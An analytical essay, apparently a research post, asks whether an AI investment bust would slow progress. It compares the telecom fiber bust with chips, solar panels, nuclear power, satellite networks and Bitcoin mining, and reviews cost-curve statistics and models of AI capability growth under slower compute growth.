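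This is the best evidence that the bust didn't cause the whole slowdown. It isn't conclusive, because carriers could have added colors by buying amplifiers for neighboring bands, like those NEC used in its experiment, but had little reason to do so while they owned dark fiber.

Some of the slowing may have begun before the crash. *Growth in the "New Economy"*, a study of American bandwidth in the 1990s, found that the total length of fiber in the United States grew by about 25% a year at the start of the decade and 18% at the end, because growth in local phone companies' fiber had slowed. Ellis, Mac Suibhne and colleagues (2016), in *Communication networks beyond the capacity crunch*, traced communication capacity over 500 years and found that its growth surged between 1987 and 1995, then fell to a minimum around 2001. They thought this swing might have foreshadowed the crash, but said it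 was difficult to establish cause. Their curve combines several kinds of system and averages each point over at least two years, so it can't show whether the slowdown or the crash came first.

### The limit on what a fiber can carry

Physics also limits how much data a fiber can carry. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon worked out the most information that anyone can send without errors through a noisy channel. For a simple channel with random noise, the limit is

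$$\frac{C}{B} = \log_2\left(1 + \frac{S}{N}\right)$$

where $C$ is the data rate in bits per second, $B$ is the bandwidth in hertz, and $S/N$ is the strength of the signal compared with the noise. To pack in more bits, a transmitter has to use more distinct signal levels, and noise makes levels that are close together hard to tell apart. The logarithm makes each improvement harder than the last. A signal 100 times as strong as the noise can carry at most 6.7 bits per second per hertz. Doubling that to 13.3 takes a signal 10,000 times as strong as the noise.

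Raising the signal power in a fiber helps only up to a point. Intense light slightly changes how the glass bends light, so strong signals distort one another, and eventually the added distortion outweighs the benefit of a stronger signal. Better glass would not help much. Winzer calculates that doubling a typical system's efficiency by reducing losses would require glass that loses only 0.0005 decibels per kilometer. The best fiber loses just under 0.15, about 300 times as much.

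Richardson and colleagues estimate that standard fiber can carry at most around 100 terabits per second in the two bands that erbium amplifiers can boost. A common commercial system in 2002 carried less than 1% of that, so this ceiling, known as the Shannon limit, can't explain why progress slowed just after the crash. It does explain why engineers have had less room to improve since, as the largest commercial systems had reached about 70% of the limit by 2016. In a more recent post, Nokia says a tenfold improvement is no longer possible.

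The ceiling also limits how much harm a delay could have done. If commercial capacity had kept doubling every year from 800 gigabits per second in 2001, it would have reached the ceiling of 100 terabits per second in about 2008. The industry actually got most of the way there eight years later. But almost nobody would have had a use for the missing capacity. If American internet traffic grew by 60% a year from Odlyzko's estimate for 2002, it would have averaged about 5 terabits per second in late 2008, and a single fiber at the ceiling could have carried 20 times that.

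Within a few years, the worry was too little capacity rather than too much. Chraplyvy's 2009 talk popularized the phrase "capacity crunch" for the point at which traffic would outgrow what a fiber could carry. Essiambre and Tkach expected a shortage within a decade, and the National Research Council cited an estimate that, without new technology, internet growth would be constrained from 2013 or 2014. Ellis and colleagues cautioned that a crunch would mean restricted supply, not a collapse.

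No obvious shortage arrived on that schedule. Better equipment appeared, carriers could use more fibers, and traffic growth slowed. Gazettabyte's *How scaling optical networks is soon to change* cites a 2023 TeleGeography study that found growth of 25% to 45% a year, depending on the region. The warnings were mainly about Shannon's limit, which the industry would have reached sooner with more research in 2003. They are sometimes read instead as a sign that the bust had left research short of money.

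### Coherent detection: a delayed idea?

An old technology, the coherent receiver, restarted progress. Ordinary receivers measure only the light's brightness, so each pulse is either on or off and carries one bit. A coherent receiver mixes the incoming light with light from its own laser, which lets it also measure the signal's phase (where each wave is in its cycle). With four distinguishable phases, each pulse carries two bits. Light can also vibrate in two directions at right angles, called polarizations, and sending a separate signal in each doubles this to four bits.

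Researchers worked intensively on coherent detection in the 1980s but struggled to synchronize the receiver's laser with the incoming light using analog electronics. The erbium amplifier then gave carriers an easier way to send signals farther, so researchers dropped coherent detection in the early 1990s, years before the bust.

Coherent detection came back in the middle of the slump. Chung cites an experiment by Tsukamoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, who used it in March 2005 to recover signals of 40 gigabits per second after 200 kilometers. Digital chips had become fast enough to measure the light wave billions of times a second and correct the mismatch between the lasers by calculation. They could also undo much of the blurring of pulses in a long fiber.

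Nortel, a Canadian equipment maker, announced the first commercial coherent system in March 2008, according to Ciena's *What is coherent optics*. The system sent 40 gigabits per second on each color of light, using components that had previously handled 10. In December 2009 Verizon switched on a line from Paris to Frankfurt that carried 100 gigabits per second in the same amount of spectrum as an older 10-gigabit signal. By then Nortel was bankrupt. Ciena bought its optical business and continued to develop the technology.

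Coherent detection went from a university-style experiment to a product in three years, faster than the roughly six years that terabit systems had taken during the boom. It had mainly needed better chips, which came from an industry with other customers. A healthier optical industry might have designed the special chips a few years earlier, and carriers with fuller networks would certainly have been keener to buy them.

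### Chips kept shrinking

Worldwide semiconductor sales also fell by about a third in 2001, from $204 billion to $139 billion, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association. Sales of chipmaking equipment fell by more than half between 2000 and 2002.

Revenue at Intel, then the largest chipmaker, fell from $33.7 billion in 2000 to $26.5 billion in 2001, and profit fell by almost 90%. Intel still raised its capital spending that year, from $6.7 billion to $7.3 billion, to move to a new generation of manufacturing. It cut capital spending to $3.7 billion by 2003, but kept its research budget close to $4 billion throughout and introduced a new generation about every two years. The table uses Intel's specifications for its mainstream desktop processors.

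| Launch | Manufacturing generation (nanometers) | Transistors (million) | Transistors per square millimeter (million) | Fastest clock speed at launch (gigahertz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2000 | 180 | 42 | 0.19 | 1.5 |
| January 2002 | 130 | 55 | 0.38 | 2.2 |
| February 2004 | 90 | 125 | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| July 2006 | 65 | 291 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| January 2008 | 45 | 410 | 3.8 | 3.2 |

Density rose 20-fold in just over seven years, or about 50% a year. Part of the increase came from giving more of each chip to memory, which packs more tightly than other circuits. Density growth shows no sign of a pause like the one in fiber records.

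Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, more than doubled in the three years after the crash and then stopped rising because faster chips ran too hot. Manufacturers responded by putting several processors on each chip. This helped with work that software could divide into parallel tasks, but helped much less with programs that had to run their steps in order.

Prices also improved, as Doms's figures showed for computers in 2001. The total computing power of general-purpose chips grew about as fast as internet traffic from 1986 to 2007, according to the National Research Council. That total depends on how many chips people bought as well as how powerful each one was.

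Chips improved faster than the optical links between them. A chart in *ON2020* (Winzer, Collings and Liu, 2018) shows the capacity of the chips that direct network traffic growing 41% a year, while the data rate of each connection to them grew 22%. Over ten years, those rates multiply chip capacity by 31 and the data rate per connection by seven. *From Scaling Disparities to Integrated Parallelism* (Winzer and Neilson, 2017) estimated that such differences could make transport networks fall behind what was needed by a factor of about four every five years.

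### Why chips and fiber fared differently

Optical companies sold most of their equipment to telecom carriers, whose spending had collapsed. Chipmakers also sold to the makers of personal computers, phones, cars and games consoles. These markets shrank in 2001 too, but people kept replacing old devices. Intel could pay for research out of its own revenue, whereas many optical start-ups depended on investors who had withdrawn.

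Chip companies also planned together through the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, which set out, years ahead, how small circuits should be at each date and which problems the industry had to solve first. Companies that made lenses or chemicals for chip factories could therefore start work before their customers placed orders. Chipmakers also knew from the roadmap roughly when their competitors would have the next generation of chips, so waiting out the slump was risky.

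The most important difference was probably that customers could use a better chip immediately. Smaller transistors made the next computer or phone cheaper or more capable, even if the factory that made older chips was half idle. But a carrier whose fiber was nearly empty gained very little from a system that could send ten times as much data through it.

An AI bust could resemble either case. If customers still wanted better models when lenders stopped paying for data centers, developers with other income could continue their research, as Intel did. If existing models already did almost everything people would pay for, progress at the frontier could slow, as it did in fiber, while use kept growing and prices kept falling.

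Evidence from one crash and two industries isn't enough to separate these causes with any confidence. Funding for optical research largely disappeared at the same time as carriers stopped needing better systems and amplifiers had no room left for more wavelengths. Timing alone is also weak evidence. Processor clock speeds stopped rising in the mid-2000s, when chip sales had recovered and Intel was making billions of dollars a year, but if they had stopped rising in 2001, many people would have blamed the crash.

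## Other busts, and what cost statistics show

Almost every discussion of an AI bust mentions the railway and fiber busts, which both left the public with something useful. That is partly why people still talk about them. Later writers have little to say about a bust that left nothing behind, so the famous busts make recovery look more common than it is.

The bias can be large. Suppose there have been 20 technology busts, and the technology recovered after ten of them. If historians wrote about eight of the recoveries and two of the failures, a reader would conclude that 80% of busts end well, when the true figure is 50%. Nobody can calculate the correction without a complete list of busts, which doesn't exist.

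Looking at less-cited busts is a partial remedy. Investors lost a great deal of money on solar panels, American nuclear power, satellite networks and Bitcoin mining, which turned out very differently from one another.

### Solar panels: a glut that cut prices

Governments competed to subsidize solar power in the 2000s because they wanted jobs, energy security and cleaner air, and private investment followed, as Ball describes in *China's Solar-Panel Boom and Bust*. By 2011 there were far too many factories. IDOS's *The Chinese challenge to global Photovoltaic markets* cites reports that world demand that year was about 27 gigawatts, while Chinese companies alone made 37 gigawatts of cells and planned to expand their capacity to 69 gigawatts.

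Factory owners then cut their spending on equipment for making solar panels by 72%, from $12.9 billion in 2011 to $3.6 billion in 2012, according to AltEnergyMag's *Solar PV Equipment Spending Declines 72% to $3.6 Billion in 2012* (2013). PV Tech's *ENF* (2013) reported that more than 350 Chinese solar companies stopped operating in 2012. Sources disagree about whether the world installed slightly more or slightly fewer panels that year than in 2011, but total installed capacity still grew by about 40%.

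Gapminder's *Solar panel price trend* (2023) gives prices in 2021 dollars. A panel cost $4.15 per watt in 2008, $0.95 in 2012 and $0.58 in 2016. The glut explains less of this fall than it seems to, because prices had hardly moved between 2004 and 2008, when purified silicon was scarce, even though installed capacity grew almost fivefold. From 2004 to 2012, the price fell by about 25% for each doubling of capacity, close to the long-run average of 26.7% for each doubling of production given in *Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026). The crash therefore seems to have returned prices to their long-run trend. Its exact course is uncertain because the price series joins two different sources at 2010, as described in Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025).

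The efficiency record for silicon cells, the share of sunlight that the best laboratory cell turns into electricity, did not track investment. It stood still throughout the boom. Solar Choice (2014) dates the 25% record to 1999. The figure was originally 24.7% and rose to 25% only because the measurement standard changed, according to UNSW's *Magic solar milestone reached* (2008). Panasonic broke the record with 25.6% in April 2014, when solar manufacturers had barely begun to recover. Panasonic also sold batteries and televisions, so it could pay for solar research out of other income. The Chinese company Longi reached 28.13% in 2026, according to China Daily's *Longi sets world records for silicon solar cell and module efficiency* (2026).

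The bust did more harm in the factories. Manufacturers spent little in 2012, and less than 5% of that went on equipment for making more efficient solar cells. The trade publication Recharge said their inability to upgrade had hampered the technology's development. Even so, the efficiency of ordinary silicon panels rose from about 17% to nearly 25% over the ten years to 2026.

Solar installations can increase even when spending on them falls. Jäger-Waldau (2026) reports in *Snapshot of photovoltaics* that investment in solar installations fell 11.5% in 2025 while new capacity rose 15%, to 697 gigawatts. Manufacturers had overbuilt again and could make 1,635 gigawatts of panels a year, although some of their production lines were too old to compete.

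### Nuclear power: plants that lasted and construction that stalled

American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, but from 1979 they ordered none for almost three decades. The US Energy Information Administration counts 259 reactors ordered over the industry's lifetime. By 1983 utilities had delayed or canceled 100 of these, nearly 45% of the capacity ordered, and had spent about $10 billion on abandoned projects, according to Power Magazine. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Canceled Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors* includes a pair of floating plants planned off the coast of New Jersey.

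Utilities finished many of the reactors they had already started. No construction began between 1977 and 2013, yet more than 100 reactors had entered service by 1990, according to *Nuclear Power in the USA*, by the World Nuclear Association, an industry group. The output of American nuclear plants rose from about 250 billion kilowatt-hours in 1980 to about 750 billion in 2000, partly because operators learned to keep them running for more of the year. The country still had 94 working reactors in March 2026, with an average age of about 44 years, according to the EIA.

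New reactors, however, were expensive to build. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, by Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, found from five decades of data that later plants of a given design cost more than the first. More than half of the increase came from "soft" factors, such as supervising workers on site, rather than from the reactor hardware. The two reactors that Georgia Power and its partners completed at the Vogtle plant in 2023 and 2024 cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. Both are smaller than the country's largest reactor, which dates from 1985.

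The collapse in orders probably pushed nuclear costs up further, since experienced builders retired or found other work. But it can't have started the rise, because costs were already going up while utilities were still ordering plants. Growth in electricity demand also slowed, from about 7% a year before 1973 to about 3% afterwards, so utilities needed fewer plants. Nuclear costs don't have to rise, though. South Korea seems to have learned from one plant to the next, according to *The structure of technological learning* (2026).

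### Satellite networks: a rescue and a long delay

Iridium, founded by Motorola, spent about $5 billion on a network of 66 satellites that let people make phone calls from anywhere on Earth. When service began in November 1998, a handset cost about $3,000 and calls cost up to $7 a minute, and ordinary mobile networks already covered the places where most people wanted to talk. Iridium had only about 20,000 customers when it filed for bankruptcy in August 1999. Its competitor Globalstar filed in February 2002. Teledesic, which had planned to provide fast internet access from 840 satellites, later reduced to 288, suspended work in October 2002 after launching a single test satellite.

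Unlike the Wabash railroad, Iridium did not earn enough to cover its operating costs. Motorola was preparing to burn up the satellites in the atmosphere when new owners bought the network for $25 million in December 2000, about 0.5% of what it had cost. They had a two-year contract worth $72 million from the US Department of Defense, and they cut the price of a call to about $1.50 a minute. Engineers had designed the satellites to last five to eight years, but many worked for almost twenty. The amplifiers on Globalstar's satellites, however, wore out, and by 2007 the company was warning that two-way calls would become less reliable.

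New technology took much longer to arrive. Iridium did not place its $2.1 billion order for replacement satellites until 2010. Fast internet access from low orbit reached the public in October 2020, when SpaceX opened its Starlink service to early customers, 18 years after Teledesic gave up. Starlink had more than nine million customers by the end of 2025.

It is hard to say how much of that delay the bust caused. SpaceX could afford to launch thousands of satellites because it had learned to land and reuse its rockets, and NASA and commercial customers had paid for many of its earlier launches. With the rockets available in 2002, more funding might only have increased Teledesic's losses.

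### Bitcoin mining: short-lived chips

Bitcoin mining is the closest of these cases to AI hardware, because miners use specialized chips that become obsolete within a few years. Miners compete to solve a numerical puzzle, and about every ten minutes the winner receives a set number of new bitcoins. Bitcoin's software regularly adjusts the puzzle's difficulty to keep that pace, so difficulty is a good guide to how much computing power miners are using.

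The price of a bitcoin fell from nearly $20,000 in December 2017 to about $3,200 a year later. Mining difficulty fell by almost a third between October and December 2018, as miners switched off machines that no longer earned enough to pay for their electricity. Difficulty passed its old peak the following June. In the next crash, the price fell from about $69,000 in November 2021 to less than $16,000 a year later, but difficulty rose by nearly half during 2022 because miners were still installing machines they had ordered in the boom.

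Sales of new mining machines fell sharply. The manufacturer Canaan reported that its revenue fell by 47% in 2019 and by two-thirds in 2023. Yet the network's computing power at least doubled in each of those years. Canaan may have lost customers to its larger competitor Bitmain, so its revenue is only a rough guide to total spending. The price of efficient machines also fell, from $119 per terahash per second (a trillion guesses a second) in May 2021 to $16 in December 2022, according to an index from the mining company Luxor.

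The best mining machines kept getting more efficient. Bitmain's leading model used 98 joules per terahash in 2016 and 57 in November 2018, near the bottom of the first crash. Later models used about 30 in 2020 and 17.5 in early 2024. Chip factories had developed smaller transistors for phones and computers, and designers of mining chips could use them too, so mining companies had not paid for most of the underlying progress.

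Bitcoin mining recovers from a crash more easily than most industries. The number of new bitcoins does not depend on how many machines are running, so if a third of the computing power shuts down, the remaining miners each receive 50% more bitcoins. An AI company might gain customers when a competitor closes, but the industry's total revenue could still fall. Bitcoin's price also recovered after both crashes, and most of the gains in computing power in 2019 and 2023 came while the price was rising.

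Cryptocurrency-mining chips could only mine, but the buildings that housed them could be reused. The mining company Core Scientific filed for bankruptcy in December 2022 and kept its machines running. It later agreed to lease much of its space and electricity supply to CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips.

### What separated recovery from stall

| Case | Spending | Installed capacity | Unit price | Frontier performance |
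|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | Factory equipment: $12.9 billion in 2011, $3.6 billion in 2012 | 72 gigawatts in 2011, 296 in 2016 | $1.77 per watt in 2011, $0.58 in 2016 | Best silicon cell: 25% from 1999, 25.6% in 2014, 28.1% in 2026 |
| US nuclear power | Orders: about 40 reactors in 1973, none from 1979 to 2007 | More than 100 reactors in 1990, 94 in 2026 | Later plants of a design cost more to build | Largest reactor dates from 1985 |
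| Satellite networks | Iridium: about $5 billion by 1998, next big order in 2010 | Iridium kept its network of 66; Teledesic never built its own | Iridium calls: up to $7 a minute in 1998, about $1.50 in 2001 | Fast internet from low orbit: planned in 1994, on sale in 2020 |
| Bitcoin mining | Canaan's revenue: down 47% in 2019, down 67% in 2023 | Computing power: down almost a third in late 2018, up 2.5-fold in 2019 | $119 per terahash per second in May 2021, $16 in December 2022 | Joules per terahash: 98 in 2016, 57 in 2018, 17.5 in 2024 |

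Long lives kept reactors and satellites in service but did not make the next generation any better. Bitcoin mining machines had the shortest lives and improved the fastest. Their short lives may have helped, since miners had to keep buying new models to stay in business.

Demand looks more important. Sales of solar panels kept growing because subsidies continued and lower prices attracted new buyers, and mining became profitable again when Bitcoin's price rose. American utilities, however, had little need for more reactors, and Iridium's phones had lost most of their market to ordinary mobile networks. Governments can supply the missing demand, as the Department of Defense did for Iridium, but its contract saved a system from the 1990s and did not pay for a better one.

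Solar panels and mining machines also consist of small units that factories make in huge numbers. A manufacturer that changes its process can see the result within weeks and try again. A utility that takes ten years to build a reactor gets few chances to learn, and its workers may have left before it builds another. Satellite internet became a mass service only after SpaceX began making satellites by the thousand.

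Research money from outside the boom helped in at least three of the cases. It came from Panasonic's other businesses, phone and computer makers, and rocket launch customers. But the US government funded nuclear research throughout the decades without orders, so outside money is not enough when nobody wants to buy the product.

These explanations are reasonable, but four cases are too few to separate four possible causes. Small units and growing demand occur together in the two clearest recoveries, so either could be the main cause. The choice of cases also affects the conclusion. If the table included supersonic airliners instead of solar panels, recovery would look much less likely, because Concorde retired in 2003 without a successor.

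### Two rules for falling costs

Statistics covering many products can help with one of these questions, which is whether costs fall because companies make more of something. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed what is now called the experience curve. If $Z$ is the total number of units that manufacturers have ever made, the cost of the next one is

$$c = c_0\,Z^{-b}$$

Each doubling of $Z$ then cuts the cost by the same percentage, $1 - 2^{-b}$. The main alternative is a steady yearly trend, a generalized version of Moore's law:

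$$c = c_0\,e^{-at}$$

Under the yearly trend, costs depend only on time, $t$, so a bust makes no difference. Under the experience curve, a bust slows the fall in costs because $Z$ grows more slowly.

The two rules give the same answer unless the growth rate of production changes. If $Z$ grows in proportion to $e^{gt}$, the experience curve becomes $c = c_0 e^{-bgt}$, which is a yearly trend with $a = bg$.

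Suppose production has been growing by 40% a year and each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20%, so the cost has been falling by about 10% a year. Manufacturers made 100 units last year and have made 350 in all, and a unit now costs $100. Then production halves to 50 units a year and stays there. The last column of the table covers another possibility, that cost depends only on annual production.

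| Years after the cut | Experience curve | Yearly trend | Annual scale only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $96 | $90 | $125 |
| 2 | $92 | $81 | $125 |
| 3 | $89 | $72 | $125 |
| 5 | $84 | $58 | $125 |
| 10 | $75 | $34 | $125 |

After five years, the cost has fallen by 42% under one rule and 16% under another, but has risen by 25% under the scale rule. All three rules would have fitted data from a long boom equally well.

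### Sixty-two technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested these rules on 62 technologies, including transistors and beer, with records covering 10 to 39 years. For each past year, they fitted the rules to the data available up to then and compared the forecasts with what happened next.

The experience curve gave the best forecasts, but the yearly trend was close behind. This was expected mathematically, because production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. The differences between technologies were about ten times as large as the differences between rules. Annual scale alone did worse at short range, which suggests that accumulated experience adds some information.

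That also limits what the study can show about busts. Nagy and colleagues point out that their database had too few examples of production that did not grow exponentially to tell the rules apart. More data of the same kind does not help much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017) found that the experience curve only slightly outperformed the yearly trend, and when one rule made a large error, the other usually made a similar error in the same direction.

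Nagy and colleagues' solar forecast, based on the yearly trend alone, has held up fairly well. Using data that ended in 2009, just as panel prices began to plunge, they projected that power from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030, with wide margins of error. They put the cost for large systems at about two-thirds of that. Jäger-Waldau gives a worldwide benchmark of 3.6 cents for systems with fixed panels at the end of 2025, which is roughly in line with the projection after allowing for inflation. But the solar bust cut investment in factories, not panel production, so it didn't really test the two rules.

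### Production that rose and fell: the Second World War

To tell the rules apart, researchers need a time when production changed sharply for reasons unrelated to cost. Otherwise, lower prices might be raising sales, rather than higher production lowering costs. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down*, used American military production in the Second World War. The armed forces ordered what they needed to fight, almost regardless of price. Orders rose enormously, then leveled off and fell, so cumulative production did not simply rise in step with time.

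Lafond and colleagues estimated how much of each change in cost went with a change in experience, and how much happened steadily over time:

$$\Delta \log c = -a - b\,\Delta \log Z$$

They did this for three sets of data. The first, which included records from Ford's archives, covered the labor hours needed to make particular aircraft, ships and vehicles. The second came partly from a formerly secret handbook that Greenwald found in the National Archives, and gave an early and a late cost for each of 523 products. The third covered prices in War Department contracts. The percentages in the last two columns follow from their estimates.

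| Data | Series | Share of cost decline due to the yearly trend | Share credited to experience | Fall in cost per doubling of experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor per unit | 152 | 33% | 67% | 14% |
| Cost per unit | 523 | 60% | 40% | 4% |
| Contract prices | 10 | 54% | 46% | 7% |

Experience and the yearly trend therefore mattered about equally, and the version published in 2022 has the same conclusion. In the earlier example, an even split would lower the cost to $70 after five years, compared with $84 under the experience curve alone and $58 under the yearly trend alone. Annual output made almost no difference once the calculation included the other two, so a fall in production should not by itself raise costs.

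For example, monthly production of one of Ford's armored cars peaked at 400 in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labor needed for each car kept falling. But an earlier study of the B-17 bomber, by Kazuhiro Mishina, found that productivity stopped improving when Boeing's Seattle plant scaled down production.

The even split is an average, and results varied a great deal between products. The estimate from contract prices was the weakest. When Lafond and colleagues let each branch of the War Department have its own yearly trend, the effect of experience disappeared from that data. They also had to estimate how much of each product manufacturers had made before the war, and other plausible assumptions raised the trend's share to as much as 70%. They had no monthly figures for research spending on each product, so some of what looks like learning from production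 may have come from research.

The result does not apply directly to a bust. The yearly trend covers everything except experience with the product, and in wartime those other factors included a huge national research effort. A financial crash could reduce research across an industry, which would slow the trend too. Peacetime busts are also rarely independent of the technology. For example, utilities stopped ordering reactors partly because costs were rising. Slow progress after a bust may therefore have the same cause as the bust.

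The wartime split still allows a rough check on the opening example's assumption that AI chips would keep improving by 40% a year per dollar after spending halved. If half of that improvement came from experience with AI chips, it would slow to about 25% a year, still well above the 15% needed to keep the stock of computing power from shrinking. If all of it came from experience, improvement would drop to about 11% in the first year and keep slowing, and the stock would shrink in the fifth year, when the chips from the last year of the boom wore out. The true share is unknown, but AI chips come from factories that also make chips for phones and computers, and those factories would keep gaining experience even if AI orders collapsed.

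## Models of AI progress when compute growth slows

Laboratories can set a record for solar cells or fiber capacity with a modest amount of equipment, but a record AI model has usually needed far more compute than the one before it. Developers have obtained most of that extra compute by spending more. After 2001, fiber research slowed partly because carriers had no use for better systems. A fall in AI spending, by contrast, could hold back the best models even if customers wanted better ones, because developers could not afford the compute to train them.

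Several researchers have tried to estimate the size of this effect. They disagree mainly about how long budgets would stay low, how much finding better methods depends on compute, and how much of the research AI could do itself.

### Bigger budgets and better chips

*Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 post by Vladimir Nesov on the forum LessWrong, compared the systems that developers had used, or were building, to train their leading models.

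| Year | Training system | Quintillion calculations per second | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips | 7 | |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | 100 | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | 1,100 | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 (projected) | | 15,000 | $140 billion |

Computing power rose about 160-fold in the first four years, or 3.55-fold a year. A dollar bought about 1.4 times as much computing power each year, so budgets must have grown about 2.5-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, budget growth accounts for nearly three-quarters of the increase. That share is larger than for chip sales as a whole because spending on the biggest training systems grew faster than total industry spending.

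If budgets stop growing, computing power will grow only 1.4-fold a year. Nesov expected budgets to stop growing by about 2029 unless AI had become an enormous commercial success, because a training system would cost $770 billion in 2030 if the trend continued. Computing power would have grown about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, but at the slower rate the next 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years.

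Some commenters on the post thought this was too pessimistic. One expected Nvidia to lose most of its profit margin, which would cut the cost of a data center by 30% to 60%. Nesov replied that this could happen only once, and that even a 60% cut would save less than three of the 22 years. Another commenter estimated growth from the supply of chips, multiplying growth in production (1.3-fold a year) by improvement in the chips themselves (1.2-fold) to get 1.56-fold a year. In the discussion that followed, Nesov moved his estimate for the end of the second 2,000-fold increase from 2050 to 2045, but expected a painful fall in investment in the early 2030s before growth resumed. One participant worried that even 1.4-fold a year might be too high, because flat sales would leave chipmakers less money for research, though phone makers would still pay for some of it.

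The growth rate before a bust is uncertain too. In a 2025 podcast, Sevilla and Edelman of Epoch AI said that compute for the largest training runs had been growing about fivefold a year, partly because the runs were getting longer. Developers can't keep lengthening them, since chips and methods improve during a run and customers are waiting for the product. Without longer runs, growth would be between 2.5-fold and threefold a year. Some slowdown was therefore likely even without a bust, so comparing growth after a bust with the fivefold trend would overstate the bust's effect.

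Developers may also run short of text. Nesov estimated that a model trained on a 2026 system could make good use of 400 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), while the best-known public archive of web pages held about 240 trillion. Developers can repeat good text several times and, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), can also train on images, video and AI-written material. If text still ran out just after a crash, progress could slow for a reason unrelated to money, much as optical amplifiers ran out of room for more colors of light at about the time of the telecom bust.

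### From compute to capability

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how slower compute growth would affect the abilities of AI models. It measures ability by time horizon, a measure developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

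The model has two equations. The first is

$$Y = F(AC)$$

where $Y$ is the time horizon, $C$ is the compute used to train the model, and $A$ measures the quality of the methods. If $A$ doubles, a developer can get the same result with half the compute. The function $F$ converts the product of the two into a time horizon. The second equation describes how methods improve:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

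Here $E$ is the compute that researchers use for experiments. The exponent $\lambda$ (lambda) sets how much research speeds up with additional experiments, and $\beta$ (beta) sets how much harder new ideas are to find as methods improve. The equation leaves out researchers, on the assumption that a shortage of compute holds back research more than a shortage of people does.

Dividing the second equation by $A$ shows that methods improve at a percentage rate proportional to $E^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. If experiments outpace ideas, this rate rises until ideas catch up, and if ideas get ahead, it falls. It therefore settles at $\lambda/\beta$ times the growth rate of $E$. If compute for training and compute for experiments both grow at a rate $g$, then

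$$\text{growth of } Y = \gamma\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g$$

where $\gamma$ (gamma) is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more training compute, with methods unchanged. Time horizon and compute had both grown at steady rates since 2019, so Whitfill and colleagues concluded that $\gamma$ was constant too. If so, time horizon grows in proportion to compute, and halving the growth rate of one halves the growth rate of the other. (These are logarithmic rates, so compute that grows fourfold a year is growing twice as fast as compute that doubles.)

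They estimate $\gamma$ at about 0.45 and $\lambda/\beta$ at about 0.95. If compute grows 3.55-fold a year, as in Nesov's post, the time horizon should double every seven and a half months, close to what METR observed.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the theory on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but were trained by the same methods, so compute explains most of the differences between them. The researchers estimated most of the time horizons from other benchmarks. If $\gamma$ is constant, the logarithm of time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope in both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups they compared, or 95% after they adjusted for models whose size and amount of training data were out of balance.

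The largest models fell slightly below the line. A curve that bends downward fits a little better and makes the forecast more pessimistic, because each further gain in time horizon then takes more compute. With that curve, a slowdown in compute growth delays AI's ability to do week-long tasks by seven years instead of two.

This test supports only the first equation. All the models in a family share the same methods, so comparing them can't show whether better methods come from experiments that need a lot of compute. The forecast depends heavily on the assumption that they do. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, with about two-thirds of the weight in research, halving the growth of compute still cut the growth of time horizon by 45%, instead of 50%. But they assumed that the number of researchers would grow only 1.6-fold a year, as it had at OpenAI.

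One forecast uses OpenAI's spending plans, in which compute grows quickly until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI that can do one-month tasks with 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than the old trend implied. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress toward them happens after compute growth has slowed. OpenAI's spending still grows in this scenario, though more slowly and from an already enormous level, so a bust that cut spending would cause longer delays.

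The data end in 2025, and time horizons have recently grown faster than the model implies. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, calculates a doubling time of about three and a half months for recent models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months and reports that METR's November update found some abilities still improving exponentially.

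When time horizon doubles every four months instead of every seven, its logarithm grows 75% faster. For compute alone to explain this, compute growth would have had to rise from 3.55-fold to about ninefold a year, but OpenAI's compute grew only about fourfold a year through 2025. Time horizon has therefore not stayed proportional to compute.

One possible reason is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that this change was worth as much as a tenfold increase in training compute. Compute that grows 3.55-fold a year takes 22 months to rise tenfold, so a single improvement of this size could have made progress look much faster for a year or two without changing the longer-run relationship. Another possibility is that AI has begun to speed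 up AI research, in which case the link to budgets may be weakening permanently.

### A lost year or a lasting slowdown

Suppose compute is growing 3.55-fold a year when a bust leaves developers with a third of what they would have had, and growth then returns to its old rate. At that rate, compute takes about 10 months to grow threefold, so every later milestone arrives about 10 months late.

Suppose that budgets stop growing and never recover their old growth rate, so compute grows 1.4-fold a year. If time horizon is proportional to compute in the way Whitfill and colleagues describe, a seven-month doubling becomes a doubling every 26 months. The table compares the two cases, with compute set to 1 at the start of the bust.

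| Years after the bust | Compute on the old trend | After a one-time threefold loss | With a lasting drop to 1.4-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 1.2 (10 months behind) | 1.4 (9 months behind) |
| 2 | 12.6 | 4.2 (10 months behind) | 2.0 (18 months behind) |
| 3 | 45 | 15 (10 months behind) | 2.7 (26 months behind) |
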